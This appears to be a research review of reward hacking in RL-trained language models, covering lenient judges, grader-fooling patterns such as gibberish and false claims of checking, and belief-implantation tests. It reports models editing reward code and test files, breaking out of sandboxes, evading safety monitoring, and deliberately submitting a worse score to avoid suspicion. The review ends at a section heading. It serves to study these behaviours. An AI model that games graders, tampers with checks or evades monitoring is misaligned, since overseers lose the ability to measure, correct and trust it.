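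A more lenient judge is enough to cause trouble in training. Acceptance rose by 11 to 14 points for right and wrong answers alike, so a policy that began adding such explanations would raise its average score by about 12 points without changing any answers, and GRPO would reinforce the explanations. The usual test of a judge, its overall accuracy, would hardly reveal this. Accuracy fell by less than two points because accepting more right answers almost offset accepting more wrong ones.

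Two control conditions help to separate false evidence from a blind spot. Generic text that looked like an explanation but said nothing about the question made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The techniques that other models rated most rhetorical worked no better than those rated least rhetorical. The judges responded to text that supported the particular answer, which is how they would behave if they treated the explanation as evidence. Judges can evidently fail through a blind spot too, because empty text worked on the graders that Zhao and colleagues tested, though those graders had a reference answer and were grading responses that contained no answer.

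However, the judges in this experiment could see the image, so they had the information they needed. Cai and colleagues also gave them deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges could answer these questions themselves 93.2% of the time, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that use websites. The researchers left an agent's actions and screenshots unchanged and rewrote only its account of them. Invented reports of progress raised two judges' false-positive rates by 20 to 30 points, while changes of style raised them by 5 to 10. A false claim can thus mislead even a judge that could check it, which the comparison with a picture in front of a camera doesn't explain.

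The effect of explanations also depended on the judge. For the eight open models that Cai and colleagues tested, adding explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points on average. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models, but rose slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and considerably for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some judges therefore resist text that misleads others. But explanations made Luna more accepting on a second set of images, so a judge that resists misleading text on one kind of question may not resist it on another.

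Experiments on text alone also show large differences. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), adding persuasive remarks to mathematics solutions changed GPT-4.1 mini's average scores by between −4.0% and +3.0%, depending on the remark and the problem set. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and not just its result. Unlike Su's judge, both ignored changes of style, but they missed different logical errors. One failed to penalise solutions to a different question but partly detected invented reasoning, and the other did the reverse. These weaknesses differ so much between graders that they look like blind spots.

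The experiment by Cai and colleagues does not directly test trained policies, because another model wrote the explanations on request and nobody trained a policy on the judges' verdicts. A closer test would take text that a policy had learned to write, such as Su's "Key context" sections, and attach it to right and wrong answers from an untrained model. Researchers could also give a judge known biases before training, then compare what the policy learns with those biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this.

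The crossed design could also include a condition that gives the judge accurate information about whatever the text misreports. For "I checked this", that would be a trustworthy log of whether a check took place. If the sentence raises the score only because the judge takes it as evidence of a check, the log should remove the gain for false claims and leave it for true ones. If the judge rewards the sentence itself, the gain for false claims should remain. The results with web agents suggest that some of it would remain, because those judges already had a record of what the agent had done.

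## Whether trial and error alone explains which manipulation is learned

GRPO can reinforce only text that the policy has written. A policy that learns manipulation by trial and error should therefore end up with a pattern that it already wrote occasionally and that its grader accepted, whereas a reward-seeker could adopt a pattern that it had almost never written. Researchers can test the trial-and-error account by measuring how often a policy writes each pattern before training, then checking whether that frequency, together with the grader's errors, predicts what the policy learns.

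### Probing the grader alone

The grader's errors are not enough to predict which manipulation a policy learns. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with a two-stage grader. A program compared each answer with the reference, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program rejected, since some were correct but written in an unexpected form. The small model was a general-purpose reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters in one run, and the same model fine-tuned to verify answers in another. Fine-tuning improved its grading of ordinary responses. Among answers the program had rejected, the model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%.

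The policy trained with the more accurate verifier learned to exploit it. After about 450 iterations, its reward surged while its scores from GPT-4o, the gold standard, kept falling. It had begun to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, and nobody had planted either pattern. The policy trained with the general-purpose model kept solving problems.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the two models would accept 13 kinds of worthless answers to 471 problems. The table shows the percentage each model accepted for four of these kinds.

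| Kind of answer | General-purpose model | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lone symbols | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Gibberish | 20.8 | 10.6 |
| Claim of authority that the answer is right | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| Claim that a proof exists, with no proof | 25.5 | 27.6 |

The general-purpose model accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy learned to write gibberish only against the fine-tuned one. The probe results did match the training outcome for a verifier called xVerify, which outputs a verdict without reasoning first. It accepted almost none of the probe answers, and a policy trained against it did not exploit it. So probes can identify a grader with almost no weaknesses, but when a grader has several, they don't show which one a policy will find, or whether it will find any.

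Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the general-purpose model, but a later experiment points to a simpler explanation.

### Frequency times acceptance

Lyu and colleagues reasoned that training can strengthen a pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such occasions in one training step the pattern's *exposure*:

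exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × false-positive rate

The runs used 256 responses a step. If the policy writes a pattern in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.61, or about 6.2 rewarded responses a step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that the policy writes in only 0.3% of its responses has an exposure of about 0.7. Training is therefore more likely to find the first pattern, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

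The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and seven judges compared its answers with a reference. The 14 pattern families were the 13 from Huang and colleagues' probes plus the empty openers that led to the collapse Zhao and colleagues saw. They included bare claims of correctness, instructions to the grader and imitation system messages. A response counted only if the pattern replaced real work, so a full solution that ended with "I checked this" would not count.

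The untrained policy almost never wrote any of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues introduced them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies, rotating the frequencies so that every pattern had each frequency once. Across three runs against the same judge, each pattern's starting frequency therefore changed while its false-positive rate stayed the same. If the judge's weaknesses alone determined which pattern the policy learned, it should have learned the same one in every run.

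Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four of these crossed four judges with three starting policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Another nine used three further judges on the hard problems, and the last three were controls with nothing planted. The policy answered test problems every ten steps. They counted exploitation as starting when the share of test answers that showed a pattern and that the judge wrongly accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

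For the 12 runs in which the policy exploited its judge, the table shows how often each predictor, measured before training, correctly predicted the pattern that the policy exploited first. The last column gives each predictor's AUROC for the 24 crossed runs. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | First pattern named, of 12 runs | AUROC |
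|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate alone separates exploited from unexploited patterns quite well, and exposure adds only 0.037 to the AUROC. Exposure has a much clearer advantage in predicting which pattern wins. In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency, but it had the highest exposure, which is the product of the two. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse predictor than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.379.

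Exposure also predicted when a pattern took over. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over, and above that level the time to takeover was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Lyu and colleagues' fitted formula predicts takeover at about step 43 for an exposure of 6.2 and about step 144 for an exposure of 1.92. Each pattern that took over had collected a few hundred rewarded responses by the time it did.

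These results offer another explanation of what Huang and colleagues saw. Lyu and colleagues used the same two models as judges, with the same starting policies for both. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an empty opener on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the general-purpose model. (Huang and colleagues' percentages differ because they averaged over several strings of each kind, and strings of the same kind can differ greatly.) The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier from all three starting points, but it exploited the general-purpose model only from the one where some pattern's exposure against that judge exceeded 1.92. This policy was much smaller than Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy, so the general-purpose model can't be protected by a policy's lack of strength, and a policy that writes the right pattern often enough can exploit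 it.

### Two planted patterns, and one blocked

Planting 14 patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to be contaminated by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests, each with only two patterns planted in a total of 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors, and they recorded their predictions before training. They ran each pair twice, and the table gives the values for the first run.

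| Pattern with higher exposure | Share × false-positive rate | Exposure | Other pattern | Share × false-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% × 0.61 | 3.3 | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% × 0.90 | 1.4 |
| Lone symbol | 2.5% × 0.69 | 4.3 | Empty opener | 0.7% × 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% × 0.90 | 3.2 | Imitation system message | 1.9% × 0.30 | 1.4 |

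In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, each time within the predicted range of steps. The claim that a proof exists appears in two pairs with the same judge and the same false-positive rate. The policy exploited this claim first in the pair where it wrote the claim more often, but not in the pair where it rarely wrote it.

In four more runs, a filter rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two of the runs, the filter blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy still exploited another pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

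The prediction that failed was for imitation system messages. The judge accepted 30% of them, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output, so the policy gained little by writing one. Exposure counts how often a pattern is rewarded but doesn't account for how often other responses are rewarded. This is also why exposure predicts only the first pattern to take over. In six runs a second pattern took off later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, its responses are compared mostly with each other, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can displace it, provided that the policy still writes that pattern occasionally.

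### Why the policy exploited its judge only on hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on the hard problems, which the untrained policy solved about 17% of the time, versus 76% for the easy ones. Twelve pairs of runs shared a judge and a starting policy and differed only in the problems. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

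GRPO's formula for the advantage explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight responses. The mean reward is *q* and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7), so an accepted response has the advantage

(1 − *q*) ÷ √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

In the earlier example of a group of eight, an accepted response's advantage is about 2.5 at *q* = 1/8 and 0.54 at *q* = 3/4. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only accepted response in its group, so it has a large effect on the policy. On an easy problem, its effect is smaller because several correct answers are accepted too. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The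 judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted the patterns equally often on both sets.

A larger share of accepted responses also removes the reason to use a trick at all. On average, a pattern's advantage in standard deviations is (FPR − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), where FPR is its false-positive rate. For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this is about +0.98 when *q* is 0.21 and −0.06 when *q* is 0.64. On the easy problems, then, the policy's ordinary work succeeds about as often as the trick. When Lyu and colleagues added this correction to exposure, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993. (The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

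The *q* in these formulas is the share of answers the judge accepts, right or wrong. Wang's frozen judges accepted 47% to 78% of the policies' answers before training, and most of the policies still learned to fool them with plausible but wrong solutions. A high starting *q* therefore protects against patterns that the judge accepts at a moderate rate, but not against errors that it nearly always misses.

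We can't infer from the concentration of manipulation on hard problems whether the policy was reasoning about its judge. A policy that cheated deliberately would also have more reason to do so on problems it couldn't solve.

### What the product rule says about foresight

The exposure formula favours the overoptimization view because neither of its factors involves what the policy believes or expects. A policy that knew its judge's weaknesses would have chosen the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the winning pattern had the highest rate in only half of the runs. Changing the planted dose changed the winning pattern even though the judge stayed the same. The delay before exploitation began also looks like accumulation. An explanation based on plans would add nothing for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that replaces its work with a single symbol.

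Other experiments give no sign that more capable policies find weaknesses faster, at least among very small policies. In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the policy with the larger disadvantage in ability relative to its judge fooled it sooner, by a factor of 3.5 in one comparison. One would expect the opposite if fooling a judge depended on outmatching it. But Wang had only 12 pairings of policy and judge and could not separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap in ability, so the result on timing is inconclusive.

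The weakness of the argument is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns through fine-tuning. Of 174,760 responses they had sampled from the original policy, only 19 belonged to any of the 14 families. At that rate, a 300-step run would contain about eight examples from all the families combined, whereas every winning pattern in the main runs collected at least 234 rewarded responses before it took over. Consistent with this, the three controls with nothing planted showed no exploitation, even against the most vulnerable judge. The experiment therefore shows which pattern wins once a policy writes several of them fairly often, but not how a policy starts writing them. A more capable policy might start by reasoning that a grader could be open to persuasion.

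Exposure counts a pattern however the policy came to write it, so it would not reveal the difference. The product rule could therefore hold perfectly for a policy that was becoming a reward-seeker. It would fail only if the policy changed faster than its rewards could explain, for example if it switched to a pattern it had hardly ever written as soon as a filter blocked the one it used most. Lyu and colleagues' policy didn't do that, because it was already writing every pattern it switched to.

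### Manipulation that nobody planted

A policy can also supply the missing step by chance rather than by reasoning, because large training runs produce so many responses that even very rare text turns up. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 responses per iteration, or about 3.7 million in the 450 iterations before its reward surged. If it wrote worthless patterns as rarely as Lyu and colleagues' original policy did, about 400 of those responses would have contained one. The comparison is rough, because the verifier would have rejected many of the 400, each response counts for less in a larger batch, and the policies were different models. But it makes discovery by chance plausible for symbols and gibberish, which take no insight to produce.

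A policy may also make some errors so often that finding one the judge rewards doesn't depend on luck. In one of Wang's pairings, about three-quarters of the early training responses were wrong and the judge's false-positive rate was 27%. With 64 responses a step, the judge accepted about 13 wrong answers per step from the start. These errors were of many kinds, so the judge accepted any single pattern less often than that. The high total may still explain why small policies tend to produce plausible mistakes in unplanted runs, since they give the judge many such mistakes to reward and hardly any pleas or forged notices.

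Self-praise can also emerge without planted examples, though slowly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge modified to give a fixed bonus to any response with a chosen feature, such as explicit self-praise, phrases of blessing, certain words or a particular format. The policy took 478 steps to begin exploiting the bonus for self-praise on an instruction-following task and 460 on medical questions. It began exploiting the bonus for blessings after 68 steps on the medical questions but never did so on the other task. The same model included self-praise 95% of the time when asked to, so the delay was not due to inability. But the policy was not told that self-praise earned a bonus, so even a policy inclined to please its grader would have had to guess.

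The paper reporting that experiment proposes a different predictor, which is whether a feature tends to accompany good responses early in training. The policy took longer to discover features that had tended to accompany bad responses in the first 60 steps, as self-praise had. When GRPO reinforces good responses, it would also reinforce the features that often occur in them. Neither this predictor nor starting frequency requires the policy to anticipate anything, and the experiment had only six runs with exploitation, too few to choose between them.

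Fine-tuning data can also introduce a pattern by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the code that tests the solution, so a model could pass by solving the puzzle or by editing the files. The reward came from running the tests, so this is tampering with a program rather than a language-model grader, but how the behaviour starts is still relevant. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and kept those that passed the tests. Cheating solutions also passed, and they made up 1.2% of the final set.

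Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. Several of the others began cheating after fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, usually within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two Qwen models ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after this fine-tuning. A larger share of cheating solutions led to earlier cheating when the number of examples was held fixed.

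The contamination may also have influenced how the models cheated. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the contaminated solutions almost always rewrote the checking code to pass everything. A 3-billion-parameter model that had not seen them changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. This is only weak evidence, because the models also differ in size. The difference in how they cheated fits the trial-and-error account, in which a policy amplifies what it already does, but the smaller model found a way to cheat without any examples.

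Such discoveries are hard to produce on demand. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, reports that it was unexpectedly difficult to get models to exploit coding problems through reinforcement learning alone. In a related experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on solutions that exploit flawed tests, then searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Early in training, the reasoning contained none of these words for 62.5% of 56 exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits later in training. EleutherAI says the early exploits look "accidental" and the later ones look "deliberate".

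A word search is a crude measure of intent, and training a model directly on exploits, with hints in the prompts, may change it in ways that reinforcement learning would not. Still, the result suggests that a single policy could start with trial and error and later reason about the grader. If so, researchers could infer little from the pattern a policy learns first about why it writes that pattern later.

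## Whether the policy acts on beliefs about its grader, and whether this extends to reward code

Word counts like EleutherAI's can't establish why a model cheats, so a more direct test is to change what it believes about its grader.

Changing only what the model knows about its user's wishes is not enough to show whether it acts on beliefs about its grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this in 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the figures. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat. Asking it not to "reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%, and asking it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. A policy that cheats from habit would ignore such requests, but so would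 a reward-seeker that expected its grader to keep rewarding the cheating.

### Teaching a model a false belief

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them on synthetic documents. They began with a description of a fictional world, for example one in which OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher marks to programs that use double quotation marks. A language model extracted the facts from this description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as it had been trained on ordinary text originally. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on that information, because the model might have imitated such a system even if it was not trying to satisfy the grader.

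Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may not believe it. Some of the invented facts are absurd. In one document, OpenAI's leaders treat double quotation marks as a reflection of the company's core values. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model sides with the user because it expects graders to reward that choice, so its apparent loyalty is reward-seeking.

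Their early experiments failed because they instilled one belief at a time. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would surely want to comply with the law, and started using them. Models trained to please different authorities therefore responded about equally to documents about any of those authorities. A test that changed only beliefs about the grader would have the same problem.

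### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The final method sets two authorities against each other. Højmark and colleagues train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers some feature *f* and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the measure is

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the grader prefers the opposite)

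In one of their tests, Broken Promises Coding, the model can finish a programming task only by using a restricted tool. To get the necessary access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. Here *f* is breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

The first three rows of the table show the results we would expect from three simple policies. The last two show results for an early and a late checkpoint (saved versions of the model) from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

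| Policy | Promises broken when the grader wants completion and the leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the grader wants honesty and the leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks promises from habit | Many | Many | About zero |
| Follows its developer | Few | Many | Negative |
| Follows its grader | Many | Few | Positive |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% | +16 points |
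| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% | +78 points |

A fixed habit can't explain the late checkpoint's results. Both copies started from the same weights, faced the same task, and read about honesty and about finishing tasks. They differed in which authority they believed wanted honesty and which wanted the task finished. A wish to obey the developer would have produced a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues also ran a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

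Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader wanted tasks finished. Only the opposite belief changed its behaviour much. One explanation is that the model had already learned to expect rewards for finishing tasks, which would be natural after that kind of training.

The early checkpoint is harder to interpret, because the test is better at ruling out a habit than at establishing one. A gap near zero could come from a model that ignores both authorities or from one that gives them equal weight. Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty had made honesty more salient.

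### The trend during training

A model has other reasons to care about honesty, so Højmark and colleagues did most of their measurements on three matters of Python style that have no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code catches errors or stops at once. Their four authorities were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU regulation. The regulation was a control, because a model has little reason to think about EU law while coding.

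Four authorities make six pairs. Three style choices per pair, with two directions for each, gave 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 across the study's four o3 checkpoints. Each fine-tuned model took 14 coding tests.

In the three pairs that included the grader, the models increasingly sided with it between the early and late checkpoints. In the other three pairs, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. To compare style choices with different starting rates, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds, which converts a rate *r* to log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). On this scale, a change from 50% to 60% is 0.41 and a change from 95% to 99% is 1.65, because the second multiplies the odds by more. The promise-breaking gaps come to about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

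The pairs without the grader are evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints simply respond more to any authority they read about, but they don't rule it out completely. A model that gave equal weight to users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it had absorbed the documents, while a constant preference for the grader would show up more strongly as absorption improved. Højmark and colleagues considered this explanation and several others, including the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the trend.

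The trend also varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems and on the coding style of the Broken Promises task. On programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, and on tasks that combined code with a moral dilemma, the gap grew for some pairs of authorities and was uncertain or slightly negative for others.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody has independent knowledge of what o3 was trying to do, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over the user by 81 percentage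 points.

But on the three other sets of tasks, the version that should have pleased users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. This version had still moved towards the user compared with the original. How the gap changes between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than the size of a single gap. The documents about one authority may also be more convincing than those about another, which would bias every gap but not the difference between two checkpoints given the same documents.

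A more independent check used gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a reward for passing unit tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour, in percentage points, for comprehensions and loops.

| Model | Original | After learning to edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
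| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Editing a test file is unrelated to writing list comprehensions, and the synthetic documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. If the models had only learned to edit tests, their coding style should not have become more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences. The much larger change in gpt-oss-120b is also consistent with Redwood's impression that this model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

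Each of these rates comes from a single fine-tuned model. In an early check with a smaller model, Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times with different samples of documents, and the final rates varied by only four points. This spread understates the noise because any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, but a rise of 53 points is far too large to be noise.

### What the gap leaves open

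These experiments don't involve text directed at the grader. The grader in the documents is an automated code grader, and the behaviours are coding style and honesty towards a supervisor or regulator. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment closer to this subject, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model beliefs about what reward models prefer and found that it behaved in line with those beliefs.

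The method would be easy to adapt to claims such as "I checked this". Researchers would teach one copy of a trained policy that graders give credit for reports of checking and that users find these reports irritating, and teach another copy the reverse. They would then count how often each copy reports a check that never happened.

Even a large gap in this experiment would be evidence only about the policy at the end of training. To find out whether the policy first arrived at the sentence by trial and error, researchers would have to repeat the test on checkpoints from before and after the sentence became common.

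A small gap would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents failed to change its behaviour. Models that can recite an implanted fact when asked don't always recall it during a complex task. The rising trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short problems.

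The test could also miss some related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AI systems that seek strong reinforcement for each action, or that seek deployment regardless of the reward they receive. A model that seeks deployment might side with the developer's leadership against the grader, because the leadership decides what to deploy. Its grader gap would then be negative, and it would look like a model that shares its developer's intentions.

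### Awareness of graders that models don't put into words

The gap measures behaviour, so it can detect reward-seeking in a model whose written reasoning never mentions a grader. There is evidence that such models are common. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to tempt models, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata reveals a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should produce an even number and answers 4.

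Researchers can also look for signs of grader awareness in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an analysis of grader awareness that the model does not verbalise in its training transcripts. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that a monitor that reads activations found signatures of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up.

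A model can be aware of its grader without seeking reward. Anthropic's work on another model, Claude Fable 5, comes closer to showing that a model's representation of its grader affects its behaviour. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could tell easily exploited environments from harder ones, and both this distinction and unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic altered the activations to suppress the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A policy that had only learned habits would not need such a representation to earn its reward. However, suppressing part of a network can also do general damage, so the crucial comparison is with an unrelated change of the same size.

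A model's beliefs about its grader can lead it to aim for less than the highest possible score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Under the causal definition, this is a clear case of tampering with evidence. An imperfect score normally indicates that a model worked out the answers itself, and here the model introduced the imperfections to give that impression. Plain overoptimization doesn't explain this well, since the model gave up part of its score to avoid suspicion.

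### From flattery to the reward code

If some policies act on beliefs about their graders, they may do more than write persuasive text. The score also depends on code, and a policy with access to that code could raise its reward without persuading the grader. *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that predates today's models, was the first to find that a language model could go from milder forms of gaming to changing this code without being trained to do so.

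Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a curriculum of training environments with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the earliest, a model earns reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it can alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. In the last, it can access a version of its own code, including the part that computes its reward. Anthropic never trained the model in this last environment and only observed its behavior there.

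These stages correspond closely to the categories that the tampering debate tries to separate. Echoing a user's views wins approval with words alone, as persuasive self-assessment does. Altering the checklist means the record no longer reflects the work, so it closely resembles putting the picture in front of the camera. Editing the reward code is reward-function tampering in the strict sense.

The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A control model, trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference.

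Anthropic also found that learning sycophancy made models more likely to alter checklists, and learning to alter checklists made them more likely to edit their reward, in each case without direct training on the new behavior. When Anthropic trained sycophancy out of a model that had been through the whole curriculum, reward tampering fell substantially but did not disappear. This is some evidence that the two behaviors have a common cause, because if they were unrelated, removing sycophancy should not have reduced reward tampering. But the retraining may also have made the model more honest or cautious in general, which would reduce tampering even if it had no special link to sycophancy.

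The experiment made it unusually easy for the models to consider tampering. Anthropic told them that they were in training, gave them a hidden scratchpad where they could plan without oversight, and deliberately rewarded dishonesty. The models still rarely took the final step of tampering. Anthropic made no claim in 2024 about how models of that time would behave in realistic settings.

### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

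A more recent experiment was much closer to ordinary training. Anthropic trained a model the size of its Claude Opus models with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments that the company knew were open to reward hacking. It considers the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible example of what a developer might produce without much effort to prevent and detect such hacks.

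Hacker-Opus learned to exploit its environments, and it also behaved worse in situations it had not trained on. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked computers outside the test to get an answer key. It also tried to evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The checkpoint Anthropic started training from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

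While it did these things, the model expressed a strong desire in its written reasoning to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaviour could not raise its score. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current episode. In Carlsmith's terms, Hacker-Opus looks like a reward-on-the-episode seeker rather than a schemer.

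The difference between tests with and without a grader is good evidence against a general tendency to break rules, but weaker evidence against a habit of cheating that depends on context. All 80 environments presumably contained tests, scores or other signs of grading, and a model could learn to cheat whenever it saw such signs without aiming for a score. The same results would follow if an obvious grader made the situation resemble training. The model's written reasoning favours the reward-seeking explanation, as does its use of elaborate attacks that its starting checkpoint never attempted. A stronger test would be to keep a visible grader in place, give two copies of Hacker-Opus opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and see whether their cheating differed accordingly.

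The lack of evidence for longer-term aims is only moderately reassuring. Hacker-Opus showed few signs of misalignment in ordinary behavioural tests, although it attacked other systems in Anthropic's simulations. A model that cared about reward in later episodes would have more reason to behave well during tests, so they would be even less likely to expose it.

### When one route closes

How a policy reacts to a blocked exploit is another clue to whether it is seeking reward. When a filter blocked the pattern that Lyu and colleagues' small policy used most, the policy shifted to patterns it was already writing. A reward-seeker could instead look for new patterns.

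Rogero describes agents that seem to do this. When Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to achieve the same thing. At OpenAI, models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator rights. OpenAI withdrew those rights and repaired the weaknesses in July 2026, then continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

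These cases fit reward-seeking, but trial and error could also explain them. Training continued after each route closed, and an agent tries a great many commands during training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to freeze the policy's weights before blocking the exploit, so that new rewards couldn't explain a switch to another route.

### Whether persuading a judge leads to editing the reward

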